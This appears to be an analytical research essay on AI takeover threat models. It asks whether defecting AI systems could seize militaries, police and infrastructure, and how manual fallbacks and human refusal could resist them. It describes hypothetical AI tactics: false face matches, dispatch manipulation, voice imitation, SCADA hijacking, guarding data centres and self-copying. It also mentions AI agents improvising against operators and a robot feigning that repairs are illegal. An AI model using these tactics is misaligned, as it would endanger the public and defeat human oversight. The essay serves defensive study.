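In a passage that Steckler quotes, Ajeya Cotra imagines rogue agents gradually gaining control of an AI company's operations and of the development of its future models. By then, she writes, "governments and militaries may fully depend on these systems". Steckler names Ryan Greenblatt and Carl Shulman among others who have described similar futures, and cites the LessWrong post *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* as a summary of this school of thought. He says a common assumption in these scenarios is that rivalry between states will push armies to rely on AI.

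The war in Ukraine gives this assumption some support. Jamming breaks the link between a drone and its pilot, which makes drones that need no link more valuable. Pilots have also become prime targets, so each side can save lives by flying drones without them. An army that needs a pilot for every drone can only attack with as many drones as it has pilots. Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law told The Kyiv Independent that full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100". McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such incentives will lead armies to stop using humans to choose targets altogether.

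Ukrainian commanders at first resisted FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they seemed too primitive. They adopted both because they would otherwise have lost more territory. The American government is already trying to speed up adoption in its own forces. The White House wants them to "aggressively adopt" AI, and Hegseth has ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. Private investors put nearly $50 billion into defence technology in 2025, up from $7 billion a year a decade earlier.

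But competition pushes armies to adopt whatever wins battles, and in Ukraine this has mostly been cheap drones with human pilots. A soldier whom Steckler asked about the risk of unreliable technology at the front said his unit stops using anything that goes wrong. Armies can respond to jamming by strengthening the pilot's control, as the success of fibre-optic cables shows. Scharre also expects the speed of war to push people out of decisions eventually, but he told Rodriguez he thinks it will take decades.

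Steckler explains that armies have not adopted fully autonomous systems at scale because people still outperform them. Competitive pressure now favours human pilots, but it would favour replacing them if machines became better. How soon this pressure leads armies to automate therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves at seeing and acting in chaotic places.

### Where the two sides disagree

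Steckler and the people he criticises disagree mainly about how long it would take to automate armed forces and how complete the automation would have to be. Cotra's scenario does not require today's armies to be automated, and Steckler does not rule out that they eventually will be.

Steckler's argument about timing relies on the history of technologies that could not speed up their own adoption. Tanks, for example, could not help armies reorganise cavalry regiments, train officers or secure funding from Congress. Advanced AI might draft contracts, run simulated tests, write training courses and help engineers find substitutes for Chinese parts. This would help most with bureaucracy and testing, and least with building factories or convincing sceptical commanders. Shulman's forecast that an automated industry could build a vast robot army within months assumes that AI would also solve the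 industrial problem, which Steckler considers one of the hardest. Evidence of robots building factories quickly would do more to settle the question of timing than another improvement in military software.

The other disagreement is about what an AI would have to control. Steckler pictures it taking over the existing tanks, ships and aircraft, which would require replacing most of them. But an army can keep all its old equipment and still move most of its fighting power into drones. Kirichenko reported in October 2025 that drones caused 70 to 80 percent of casualties in Ukraine, less than four years into the full-scale war. An inventory of tanks and rifles can therefore badly overstate how much of an army's strength lies outside its drones. People were flying nearly all of the drones in Ukraine, however, so this shift did not transfer power to AI.

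An army that relies on remote-controlled drones and robots already has much of the hardware it needs for automation. If the software became good enough, many of these machines might need only a small onboard computer to run on their own. The main protection would then be that, as Steckler notes, people still have to launch and repair them, and it would be strong for as long as those people could refuse.

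AI could also weaken crewed forces without taking any of their weapons, by cutting off their fuel, orders and intelligence. Steckler's essay makes a good case that AI could not take the American arsenal, but it says less about how well American forces could use that arsenal if the AI systems supporting them defected.

Steckler's evidence about slow adoption comes mostly from the United States, a rich country with a large stock of older weapons and no war on its own territory. Countries fighting for survival have automated faster and have less to fall back on. Ukraine could reach a dangerous level of dependence years before the United States does. If the United States waited for a major war before automating, Steckler thinks the change might come too late to help it win. However, it would enter that war with an army that people could still operate.

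## Policing and the refusal of orders

Armed forces can win a war against human resistance, but holding a country afterwards is mostly police work, such as searching houses, guarding prisoners, breaking up crowds and finding people in hiding. Human police are useful to a resistance because they work in every town, know the people who live there, and have weapons, vehicles and radios. In the United States they belong to roughly 18,000 agencies, so no single commander can order them all to stand down.

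Ordinary police would do badly against combat drones. They could still protect engineers cutting power to a data centre, arrest people who help the AI systems, and keep order in a frightened city. They can also refuse to act against the public, using the same discretion Torges described in soldiers.

### How human police restrain a government

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that a government has to treat its people tolerably well partly because it needs them to staff its police, intelligence services and army. Even totalitarian states need people for this work. If a government does too much harm to its security forces, or to the part of the population they come from, those forces can overthrow it or stand by while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations.

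Automation weakens these restraints, because a machine has no relatives in the crowd. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to make security forces much more powerful. With better surveillance and autonomous military units, a state might predict unrest and shut it down before it put any real pressure on the government, and people would lose revolution as a last resort.

Rulers have reasons to want automated forces. AI systems that stay under control do not build up their own power bases or defy orders out of conviction, and they would be more distant from society than any human recruit. Tófalvi (2013) proposes in *Military Disloyalty and Regime Change* that autocrats buy loyalty with money and privileges, and strengthen it by recruiting in ways that keep the armed forces distant from society.

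*Gradual Disempowerment* is about states that gradually become less responsive to their citizens without any coordinated betrayal by AI, but its argument is also relevant to joint defection. If automated police joined a defection, the AI systems would have enforcers in every town from the start, rather than having to persuade, pay, frighten or deceive people into serving them, as they would if the police were human.

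Officers who helped an AI take power would also have little security, because the AI could replace them once it had enough robots. Forethought similarly warns that a ruler who can replace workers with AI could ignore strikes and civil disobedience, and could later replace even loyal supporters.

### Building refusal into machines

In his interview with Rob Wiblin, *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, Shulman said that once security forces are largely automated, protecting democracy depends on the machines' loyalties. The machines would have to reject illegal orders, as human soldiers must, and resist illegal reprogramming, since a plotter could otherwise remove their ability to refuse. Shulman wants changes to the machines' rules to require broad agreement, such as a supermajority, and wants outsiders to be able to check that the machines follow those rules.

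These safeguards would help against a human coup, but they could make a misaligned machine harder to correct. A police robot that resists illegal reprogramming will also resist a legitimate repair if it wrongly judges the repair illegal, or pretends that it is illegal. Shulman therefore wants researchers to solve alignment as well.

Differences between people also make it more likely that someone will refuse an order. If each of 100 officers independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, at least one of them will almost certainly refuse, and on average ten will. If 100 copies of one model have the same 10 percent chance but all respond alike, there is a 90 percent chance that none refuses.

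Keeping AI out of the security forces altogether would avoid the problem, but Shulman thinks this could be very difficult in the long run. He says it would be close to disarmament in a world with thousands or millions of robots per person. No country has nearly that many robots in 2026, so governments can still keep human police without giving up the ability to defend themselves.

### Defections in civil uprisings

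The best-known evidence that refusal matters comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. The study records whether each campaign succeeded and whether the security forces defected, and it counts only large-scale breakdowns in obedience as defection, not individual desertions.

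Among nonviolent campaigns, defections multiplied the odds of success over failure by about 46. Stephan and Chenoweth describe these campaigns as forty-six times more likely to succeed, but the figure compares odds rather than probabilities. Leaving partial successes aside, a campaign with a one in three chance of success without defections would have about a 96 percent chance with them. Among violent campaigns, defections roughly doubled the odds, but that difference was not statistically significant. A review in E-International Relations, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, reports a lower overall figure from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, in which defections raise the probability of success by 60 percent.

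Many campaigns succeeded without defections by the security forces, which occurred in about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of the successful violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that in many of the European revolutions of 1989, civilians or officials changed sides but the security forces did not.

It is also unclear how far defections cause success. Chenoweth told Harvard's Belfer Center that large crowds matter because they can provoke shifts in loyalty, citing the Serbian security forces in 2000. But officers may also abandon a government because it is already losing, much as Singh found that officers in a coup try to join the winning side. The 2008 data contain one observation per campaign, from its peak year, so they cannot show whether defections came before or after the government began to lose. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design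 cannot establish causality.

Most of the later criticism is about another result from the same data, that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, argues that historians are more likely to overlook a failed movement if it was peaceful. In his simulations, adding one failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the book's main finding. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found that the book misreported some results and that reasonable changes to the statistical models weakened others. They say this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires.

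An erratum and corrected tables for Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) appeared in April 2026. Chenoweth and Stephan call the evidence "surprisingly strong" in the title of an August 2026 working paper, which Chenoweth lists in *Data Projects*.

Failed movements missing from the data may not undermine the finding about defections. If police obeyed orders and crushed a movement so early that it left little trace, adding it to the data would strengthen the link between defection and success. The size of the effect is still very uncertain, because the estimate is based on only 94 nonviolent campaigns.

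Refusal also takes several forms. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides are more likely in violent campaigns. Officers who stay at home weaken a ruler who needs police, but they do not bring weapons or vehicles to the resistance, as officers who switch sides can.

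Governments seem to be getting better at preventing security forces from refusing orders. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. Peace Magazine, citing Chenoweth's work on revolutions more generally, reports that just under 34 percent of nonviolent ones succeeded over roughly the same decade. Peace Science Digest lists as one possible reason for the decline that governments have become better at keeping security forces loyal. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) also attributes the decline to changes in the movements themselves.

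### When the opponent is a set of machines

The evidence on uprisings comes entirely from conflicts between people. Stephan and Chenoweth think peaceful protest works partly because soldiers hesitate to shoot unarmed civilians, and because violence against protesters causes outrage at home and abroad. They note that social, cultural, religious or linguistic differences between a movement and its opponents may weaken this effect. A hostile AI could differ from people more than any such groups differ from each other.

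Peaceful campaigns also make it safe for members of a regime to change sides, because nobody is threatening their lives. But people trying to regain control from defecting AI systems would probably intend to shut them down or retrain them. Even a system willing to bargain might have little reason to switch sides unless people could credibly promise to treat it differently from the others.

East Timor is a useful case because its people faced an army that felt little kinship with them. Indonesia invaded in 1975, and by 1980 it had destroyed the armed resistance along with nearly a third of the population. In 1991 Indonesian troops fired on a peaceful funeral procession and killed more than 200 people. The Timorese then sought allies among Indonesian activists and pressured the foreign governments that supported Indonesia's dictator, Suharto. The US Congress cut funding for Indonesian military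 training in 1992. After Suharto fell in 1998, his successor allowed a referendum, in which nearly 80 percent of voters chose independence.

In this account, much of the pressure on the Indonesian government came from people it depended on, while its soldiers were still willing to shoot. Technicians, miners and power station workers might be able to put similar pressure on AI systems that still need them by refusing to cooperate, even if none of the systems changed its behaviour. The history of civil resistance would offer much less hope against systems that could supply and repair themselves.

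While AI systems still depend on human workers, human police could decide whether a strike against those systems succeeds. Officers could obey the AI systems and force strikers back to work, or refuse and protect the strikers. But the police would have to know whose orders they were following. An AI that controlled a city's dispatch system might describe the strikers as terrorists and send officers to arrest them in the government's name.

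### How many enforcers it takes to control a population

If the police refused orders, the AI systems would need their own enforcers. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, offers one way to estimate how many. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), he argues that the number of soldiers and police needed to keep order depends mainly on the size of the population and little on the number of guerrillas, because most soldiers and police have to protect and control ordinary people and only a few go out to fight.

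Quinlivan compared past operations by the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 residents. The last column gives the equivalent force for a country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States.

| Case | Soldiers and police per 1,000 residents | Number for 340 million people |
|---|---|---|
| American zone of occupied Germany, after October 1945 | 2.2 | 750,000 |
| Ordinary American policing in the 1990s | 2.3 | 780,000 |
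| Indian campaign in Punjab, 1990s | 5.7 | 1.9 million |
| American intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 2.2 million |
| British campaign in Malaya, 1952 | 20 | 6.8 million |
| Northern Ireland, for more than 25 years | 20 | 6.8 million |

At the 1990s ratio, the United States would have about 780,000 police officers today. Even if all of them and the country's roughly two million troops served the AI systems, they would total only 2.8 million people, or about 8 per 1,000 residents. That is about 41 percent of the 6.8 million needed at the highest ratio, 20 per 1,000. Controlling eight billion people at that ratio would take 160 million enforcers.

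A robot could replace more than one officer because it needs no sleep. If an officer works 40 hours a week and a robot can operate two-thirds of the time, each robot does the work of 2.8 officers. At that rate, 2.4 million robots could replace the 6.8 million people. The robots would have to climb stairs, search rooms and restrain people without constant human help. Those now used in Ukraine are still far from being able to do this.

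The ratio of 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents is well known but poorly supported. McGrath's *Troop Density*, a historical study for the US Army, traces it to questionable assumptions. Quinlivan's 1995 article calls its cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and says that having enough troops does not guarantee success. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) describes how the ratio became a standard, and how Quinlivan later used it to argue that stabilising Iraq's 25 million people would take 500,000 foreign troops.

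Another analysis by The Dupuy Institute uses the number of insurgents instead. Across 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations since the Second World War, outcomes closely tracked the ratio of government forces to insurgents, and governments that outnumbered insurgents by more than ten to one nearly always won. A ratio of ten to one would require 340,000 enforcers if one American in 10,000 took up arms, and 34 million if one in 100 did. Far more people might fight a threat to everyone than join an ordinary insurgency.

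### Controlling people with fewer enforcers

Defecting AI systems could guard only the data centres, power stations and factories they needed, without trying to govern the rest of the country. Holding 500 sites with 1,000 guards at each would take half a million guards, about 7 percent of the number needed for the whole country. This could be enough to stop people from switching the systems off, though it would not meet the ordinary aims of a police force.

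How well this works depends on what the sites need from outside. A guarded data centre also needs protection for the transmission lines and substations that connect it to the public grid, or for its fuel deliveries if it runs on generators. If human technicians work inside, the AI systems have to pay or threaten them, and may have to control the towns where they live. The number of guards needed falls towards the lower figure only as the sites become self-sufficient.

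Surveillance could also reduce the number of enforcers needed. Patrols spend much of their time looking for people, and an AI with access to cameras and phones could send enforcers directly to them. If this let one enforcer do the work of four, 1.7 million people, or about 600,000 of the robots described above, could do the work of a force at the highest ratio. But enforcers would still have to travel to each location, and large numbers of people can gather in many places at once.

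Brutality has not let security forces manage with far fewer people either. In Punjab, where critics accused the security forces of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, India still needed about 115,000 soldiers and police for 20 million people. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* found that forces fighting an insurgency abroad needed more troops per resident when they relied on coercion than when they tried to win people over. It also found that protecting and controlling a population takes more troops than going after the insurgents alone, which supports the idea that an AI with narrow aims could manage with fewer.

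All these ratios come from governments that wanted a working society afterward. An AI that no longer needed people could cut off their food and electricity, or kill them, without policing them. The ratios are therefore most useful for the period when AI systems still depend on human work.

### How automated policing is in 2026

Police forces in 2025 and 2026 use AI mainly for surveillance, sorting information and writing reports. Cameras read number plates and alert officers to wanted cars. Software searches video, compares faces or drafts reports from body-camera recordings. Police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018, and many other American departments have since done the same. The drones may arrive before the first patrol car, but they mostly film the scene, and officers make any arrests.

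Imagine that every officer in a city refused to leave the station. The drones and cameras could still follow people, and a robot could shout instructions through a loudspeaker. None of them could search a flat or take anyone to jail. This makes it possible to separate the systems that inform officers from those that could coerce people without them:

| System | What it could do if officers refused to help |
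|---|---|
| Plate readers, camera analysis and face recognition | Identify and track people |
| Drones sent to emergency calls | Watch, follow and warn people |
| Dispatch software | Very little, since it needs officers to send |
| Patrol robots | Record, raise an alarm or block a narrow path |
| Remotely controlled jail doors and vehicle shut-offs | Confine people or stop them from travelling |
| Armed robots and drones | Injure or kill people |

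Patrol robots have done less than their name implies. New York's police department began testing one in the Times Square subway station in September 2023 and withdrew it within months. It was essentially a set of cameras on wheels, and officers had to accompany it.

Machines that can injure people already exist, but people have kept control of them. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with an explosive carried by a remotely controlled robot. In 2022, Axon, which makes Tasers, announced a plan for drones armed with them, then paused it after most of its ethics board resigned. If a police force bought many such machines and let software operate them, the public would lose much of the protection it gets from officers being able to refuse orders.

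Systems that only inform officers can still do harm if the officers trust them. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after face recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to a shoplifter's. A hostile AI could supply false matches deliberately, and officers who would refuse an openly illegal order might carry out an arrest that looked routine.

Hostile dispatch software could do more damage than a patrol robot, even though it has no physical power. It could send officers away from a data centre, keep units apart, or hide a call for help. People could limit the damage by dispatching officers by voice over radios that work without the software. Officers would need a way to verify who is speaking, because an AI that could imitate a familiar voice could keep giving orders over the same radio.

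## Power, communications and logistics, and running them by hand

A military can have a human crew in every tank, ship and aircraft and still be unable to fight once its supplies stop. An M1 Abrams, the main American tank, carries about 500 gallons of fuel and can burn most of it in a day of hard driving. Civilian refineries make that fuel, and private companies run most of the pipelines, ports and rail yards that handle it. American bases buy nearly all their electricity from the public grid. Spare parts come from factories whose own suppliers are often abroad. Many military orders travel over commercial cables and satellites.

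Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, play down the danger of rogue weapons. They compare a robot that escapes control to an industrial accident because it soon lacks fuel, ammunition and maintenance. But the soldiers sent to stop the robot need the same supplies. If defecting AI systems ran the depots, they could cut off the loyal units while supplying their own machines.

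Armies need only a small part of what a country produces. In peacetime the American armed forces use roughly 1 percent of the country's oil. If fuel deliveries fell by 90 percent, the remaining 10 percent would still be about ten times what the forces normally use. They could keep fighting if somebody knew where the fuel was and could send it to the right places, though hospitals, farms and food lorries would need it too. A fallback that restores a tenth of normal output may therefore be enough for an army to resist, while civilians go short of almost everything.

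The hard part of running logistics by hand can be knowing where things are. In May 2021 ransomware hit the computers of the company that operates the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down for about five days, although the pipe and pumps still worked. Petrol stations across the south-east ran dry, partly because frightened drivers filled up early.

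### Power and telephones need each other

Most power stations can't start without outside electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls. After a total blackout, engineers have to begin with the few generators that can start alone, such as some hydroelectric plants, in a process called a black start. *Parallel Power System Restoration* (2022) describes the steps. A black-start generator energises a line to a larger power station, which uses that electricity to start its equipment. Engineers then reconnect customers in small blocks, since a sudden jump in demand could shut the generators down again. They usually build several islands of working grid at once and join them later, which makes the best use of scarce black-start generators.

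People at different sites have to talk to one another throughout this process. Substation staff have to know when to close a switch, and power station staff have to be ready for the extra load. But telephone exchanges and mobile masts need electricity themselves. *A Tutorial on Resilience in Smart Grids* (2023) calls this a "cyclic dependency" that every black start must overcome. Batteries and emergency generators can power the exchanges and masts until they run out.

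Substation batteries may run down before power is restored after a widespread blackout. In a study of eight American utilities, the federal energy regulator FERC (2017) found that these batteries typically last at least eight hours, but all eight utilities thought full recovery might take more than a day. A crew that reaches a substation after its batteries have run down must bring a generator. This delays the crew's arrival at the next substation, whose batteries may by then have run down too. If a blackout outlasts the batteries even slightly, repairs could therefore take much longer.

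*Talking After Lights Out* (2021) presents an emergency network designed to break the circular dependence between power and communications. The network largely configures itself, works over whatever links survive, and provides only the services a black start needs. According to the paper, a full black start after a cyberattack could take days or weeks, depending on the attack's sophistication.

### Restarting a grid without its control system

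Grid operators normally monitor and control their equipment through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects readings from substations and sends commands back. An earlier review, FERC (2016), examined plans for recovering from a blackout but did not establish what would happen if SCADA also failed. The 2017 study covered that case, and all eight utilities said they could still restart the grid, though it would take longer and need many more people.

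Most of the extra work comes from replacing readings and commands with telephone calls. Field crews go to the substations, read out the voltages over the phone and throw switches when control room operators tell them to. Power station staff report the grid's frequency from their own equipment. In the control room, some utilities assign "pinners" to mark the state of each line with coloured pins on a paper diagram. Line workers and construction crews, who don't normally take substation readings, fill in at sites that are already running.

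Some of the difficulties FERC found were ordinary ones. Traffic could stop crews from reaching their posts, so one utility had arranged for helicopters. Many substations have a cot or two but no food or toilets, and nearby hotels might have no power. Satellite phones could run short of bandwidth when everyone needed them. One utility pointed out that a contract for emergency fuel is little use if the delivery lorries are behind electric garage doors that won't open without power.

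The study is encouraging, but it rests mainly on what the utilities said they could do, and nobody tested their claims by switching off a region's SCADA. All eight utilities took part voluntarily, and the study team had looked for competent companies, including ones with experience of hurricanes and blackouts.

The utilities said they might keep the restored islands separate if a cyberattack had caused the blackout and might still be under way. This would be especially useful against a hostile AI because a second failure could not spread across all the islands, though each would have less power in reserve and be harder to keep stable.

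### What AI runs, and what older automation runs

Computers have run much of this infrastructure for decades, and most of that automation is not AI. Protective relays disconnect a faulty power line in a fraction of a second. Automatic generation control adjusts power stations every few seconds to match demand. Both follow fixed rules, so neither could contribute to a defection unless a person or another system took control of it.

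The AI agents of 2026 can improvise, and some have done so against their operators' wishes. The defence think tank RUSI calls machines more fragile than people because they cannot improvise and, without very specific instructions, fail to recognise obviously harmful orders. That is a fair description of a relay but a poor one of these agents.

Grid control rooms use AI mostly to advise operators. It forecasts demand, wind and sunshine, looks for damage in photographs of power lines, and helps with paperwork. PJM, the largest American grid operator, began working with Google in 2025 on AI tools that process applications from new power stations. If all these tools stopped working, operators could return to simpler forecasts and keep more generators in reserve. Electricity would cost more, but the supply would continue. A hostile forecasting system could do more harm for a while, by persuading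 operators to keep too few generators in reserve on a cold evening.

Telecommunications companies have given software more freedom. It adjusts antennas, switches mobile masts to sleep mode at night, diagnoses faults and reroutes traffic, and several large operators aim to have AI fix most faults without human approval. People could not do all of this by hand, because a modern network requires far too many decisions per second. A manual fallback therefore has to be a simpler network, such as two-way radio, or people carrying messages.

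Automation varies more across ports and freight. Rotterdam has had driverless vehicles moving containers since the 1990s, under fixed rules and on closed sites. Newer software decides where to stack containers and which lorry should collect them. The American company Aurora began running driverless lorries between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but people still drive nearly all lorries. Without the dispatch software, drivers could still drive, but they would struggle to find out what to pick up and which of several thousand identical containers it was in.

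AI still directly runs only a small share of these systems, but nearly all of them depend on computers. The risk of an AI seizing control is therefore a bigger worry here than it is for crewed weapons. An AI that could break into SCADA could use automation that engineers installed long before AI was a concern.

### Four tests of a manual fallback

An emergency plan is a manual fallback only if people could carry it out when the system fails. The plan should not depend on that system, its staff should have current skills and the supplies they need, and they should have practiced it at close to full scale.

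It is easy to overestimate how independent two systems are. In September 2025, flights at Dallas stopped for hours after two cut cables disabled both the primary and the secondary data paths for the area's radar, radio and computers. According to CBS Texas' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* (2025), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also blamed a contractor for failing to ensure the backups worked. Under the hitting-set measure, two cables that look redundant on a diagram would have counted as one weakness if the same event could cut both.

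Staff have to be available as well as trained. If a utility assigns a named person to every substation, some of them will be ill or on holiday, so several of the utilities FERC studied preferred a larger pool of people who could work at any site. Manual operation also requires fuel, printed diagrams and spare parts. Large transformers are a particular problem because a replacement can take two years or more to arrive, and manual skill can't make up for a missing one.

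A manual fallback that passes a test at low demand can still fail at full demand. In January 2023 the FAA's system for sending safety notices to pilots failed at 8:28 p.m. Staff switched to a telephone hotline, which kept flights departing overnight. Fortune (2023) reported that morning traffic then overwhelmed the hotline, and the FAA grounded all departing flights.

The scarcest input sets the limit. Suppose a fallback has enough staff to deliver 60 percent of normal output, enough fuel for 80 percent, and enough telephone lines to coordinate 20 percent. If the work needs all three in proportion, its output is

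Q′/Q = min(0.6, 0.8, 0.2) = 0.2,

and dependence is 0.8. Doubling the staff would change nothing. Doubling the telephone capacity would double the output, at what might be a fraction of the price.

### How skills fade

People lose skills they don't use, some much faster than others. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 53 studies of skill decay and found that after more than a year without practice, performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations, so the average person did worse than about 92 percent of people had at the end of training. Physical skills held up better than mental ones.

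Airline pilots show the same difference. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots could still fly by hand quite well, even those who rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, working out which step came next, and noticing that an instrument had failed.

A technician who can still close a breaker may not know whether it is safe to close, because that depends on conditions at substations the technician can't see. Control room staff used to know those conditions, but they may not have worked them out from spoken reports in years. Exercises that only check whether crews can operate the switches would miss most of the decay in skills.

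Organisations also lose skills when people leave. If 4 percent of the workers who once ran a plant manually retire or resign each year, and nobody trains replacements, half of them are gone after 17 years. At 10 percent a year, it takes less than seven. The loss is easy to reverse while some of them are still around to teach, as the US Naval Academy did when it brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, roughly a decade after dropping them. After they have all gone, the skill has to be reconstructed from whatever manuals survive.

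### Six recoveries

Six failures between 2015 and 2026 show how fallbacks of very different quality worked in practice. None of them began with an AI defection.

| Case | What failed | What people did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, December 2015 | A cyberattack cut off about 225,000 customers of three power distributors | Crews drove to substations and switched the power back on by hand | Up to about 6 hours for electricity, months for full remote control |
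| Maersk, June 2017 | The NotPetya malware disabled the shipping company's computers | Staff took bookings and handled cargo without their usual systems | About 10 days to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs |
| Norsk Hydro, March 2019 | Ransomware hit an aluminium maker with 35,000 employees | Workers ran plants with manual controls and paper orders | About a week to reach 70–80 percent output in most of the worst-hit division |
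| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | The whole mainland grid collapsed | Operators black-started it in islands, with help from neighbours | About 12 hours in Portugal and 15½ in Spain |
| Starlink, July 2025 | A software failure interrupted satellite internet worldwide | Ukrainian units went on fighting without their usual video feeds | About 2½ hours |
| US flights, November 2026 | Voice and radar links became unreliable at many control centres | Controllers landed the aircraft already flying and held the rest | 4 to 5 hours, then about two days for airlines to recover |

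Ukraine recovered quickly because its grid happened to be old enough that crews still worked substations by hand, and the breakers had handles. The crews restored electricity but not the control system, so the distributors could not operate some substations remotely and had to keep people at them for months. Utilities that have cut their field staff since then may not have the people to do this.

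Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that volumes fell by only 20 percent during the ten days of rebuilding. This would put the company's dependence on its computers at 0.2, which is low for a firm that handled nearly a fifth of the world's container trade. But the figure covers the whole business, and some of Maersk's port terminals were in chaos for days. Its ships still had their crews and could sail, and its customers' computers mostly worked. Maersk was also lucky that a power cut in Ghana had taken a computer offline before the malware arrived, because that computer held the only surviving copy of a database the company needed to rebuild its network.

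Norsk Hydro's plants coped better when their work needed less information. Its smelters, which make the same metal every day, kept running almost normally with extra manual work. Plants that shape aluminium to each customer's order fell to about half their usual output at first, and a unit that makes parts for buildings nearly stopped. In some plants, retired workers came back to show their colleagues how to run the machines the old way. An army's supply system is much more like the made-to-order plants than the smelters, because thousands of units need different parts in different places.

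The blackout of 28 April 2025 tested whether operators could restart a grid, but not whether they could do it without computers. At 12:33 the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed completely. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. According to Power Peak Digest, some of the first black-start attempts failed and some lines tripped repeatedly, but by 15:30 Spain had eight electrical islands running. Portugal's transmission grid was back at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at 04:00. *Blackout and system restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) found that Spain was meeting 99.95 percent of its demand by 07:00.

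Those 15½ hours are nearly twice as long as an American substation's batteries typically last, and restoration took that long even though the equipment was intact and there was no attacker. ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) reports that hydroelectric plants and connections to France and Morocco helped restore supply. If the French and Moroccan grids had gone down too, Spain would have had to rely on its own black-start generators, some of which failed at the first attempt.

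The Starlink failure is the closest of the six to a military test. Ukrainian units use the service, which SpaceX owns, to connect headquarters with the front and to share live video from drones. On the night of 24 July, it stopped working along the entire front. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that units continued combat missions without the video and used attack drones for reconnaissance. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose company's software gathers the feeds from thousands of drone crews, called it a huge risk to depend on the internet for command and wanted local links instead. The outage showed that soldiers could fight for two and a half hours without Starlink, but not whether they could have done so for a month, or during a major Russian assault timed to coincide with the outage.

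In the American flight grounding, the backup line helped spread the failure. On 13 November 2026, a contractor was connecting new equipment in Arkansas and didn't know that the main fibre-optic line had a fault. FAA chief Bryan Bedford told Congress that forcing the change through set off a flood of signals on the backup copper line, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). The contractor, L3Harris, gave a somewhat different account, pointing to two incompatible types of router. *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles away* (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported that the problem reached as many as 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres.

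Every aircraft in the air landed safely using procedures that pilots and controllers already knew. Pilots can also talk to each other directly by radio, and a control tower that loses its radio can signal with bright lights. Airways Magazine's *Explained* (2026) adds that the FAA never lost all its radar or communications and stopped departures as a precaution. The fallback brought traffic safely to a halt but did not keep it moving, and dependence was close to 1 for the departures that were stopped. A society needs fallbacks that stop systems safely to avoid crashes and explosions in the first hour of a defection, but it also needs fallbacks that keep systems running to feed itself in the weeks after.

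### An opponent who keeps attacking

All these recoveries had advantages that a joint defection might remove. Ukraine's distributors lost only a small part of the national grid. Maersk could buy new computers, and Norsk Hydro had outside specialists and clean backups. SpaceX's engineers still had working tools when they repaired Starlink. Most importantly, nobody kept causing damage for long during the repairs.

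Ukraine's grid since 2022 is a partial exception. Russia has bombed it in repeated campaigns, struck substations again after repairs, and killed repair workers. Ukrainians have kept much of the grid running, though with long scheduled power cuts and with the help of transformers from abroad and a connection to the rest of Europe's grid. Their case suggests that people can keep repairing a grid for years while a determined human enemy attacks it, if someone outside can resupply them. It is weak evidence about a worldwide failure, because there would be nobody outside to send supplies.

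A simple model shows what continued attacks do to a repair. Suppose crews can bring *r* substations back into service each day, and a hostile AI disables a fraction *q* of the working ones. The number working, *W*, changes at the rate

dW/dt = r − qW,

and settles at r/q if that is below the total. With 1,000 substations and 50 repairs a day, crews would finish in 20 days if nobody interfered. If the AI disabled 2 percent of the working substations each day, it would take about 26 days. At 10 percent a day, the crews would never get beyond 500, however long they worked.

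Manual operation helps because it lowers *q*. An AI can't hack a breaker that has no network connection and must be operated by hand. If crews ran half of the repaired substations this way, the average *q* would fall from 10 to 5 percent, and the limit would rise from 500 to 1,000. The AI would need drones, missiles or human saboteurs to attack the manual sites. But crews who are operating one substation can't repair the next, so *r* will fall unless others take over.

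Dubber and Lazar give a reason to expect such persistence. They imagine a military AI built for cyberattacks that escapes control and spreads copies of itself, or pieces of itself, across machines around the world. Defenders could never be sure they had found every copy, and removing them all might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. If they are right, engineers who repaired a control system and reconnected it to the network would risk another failure.

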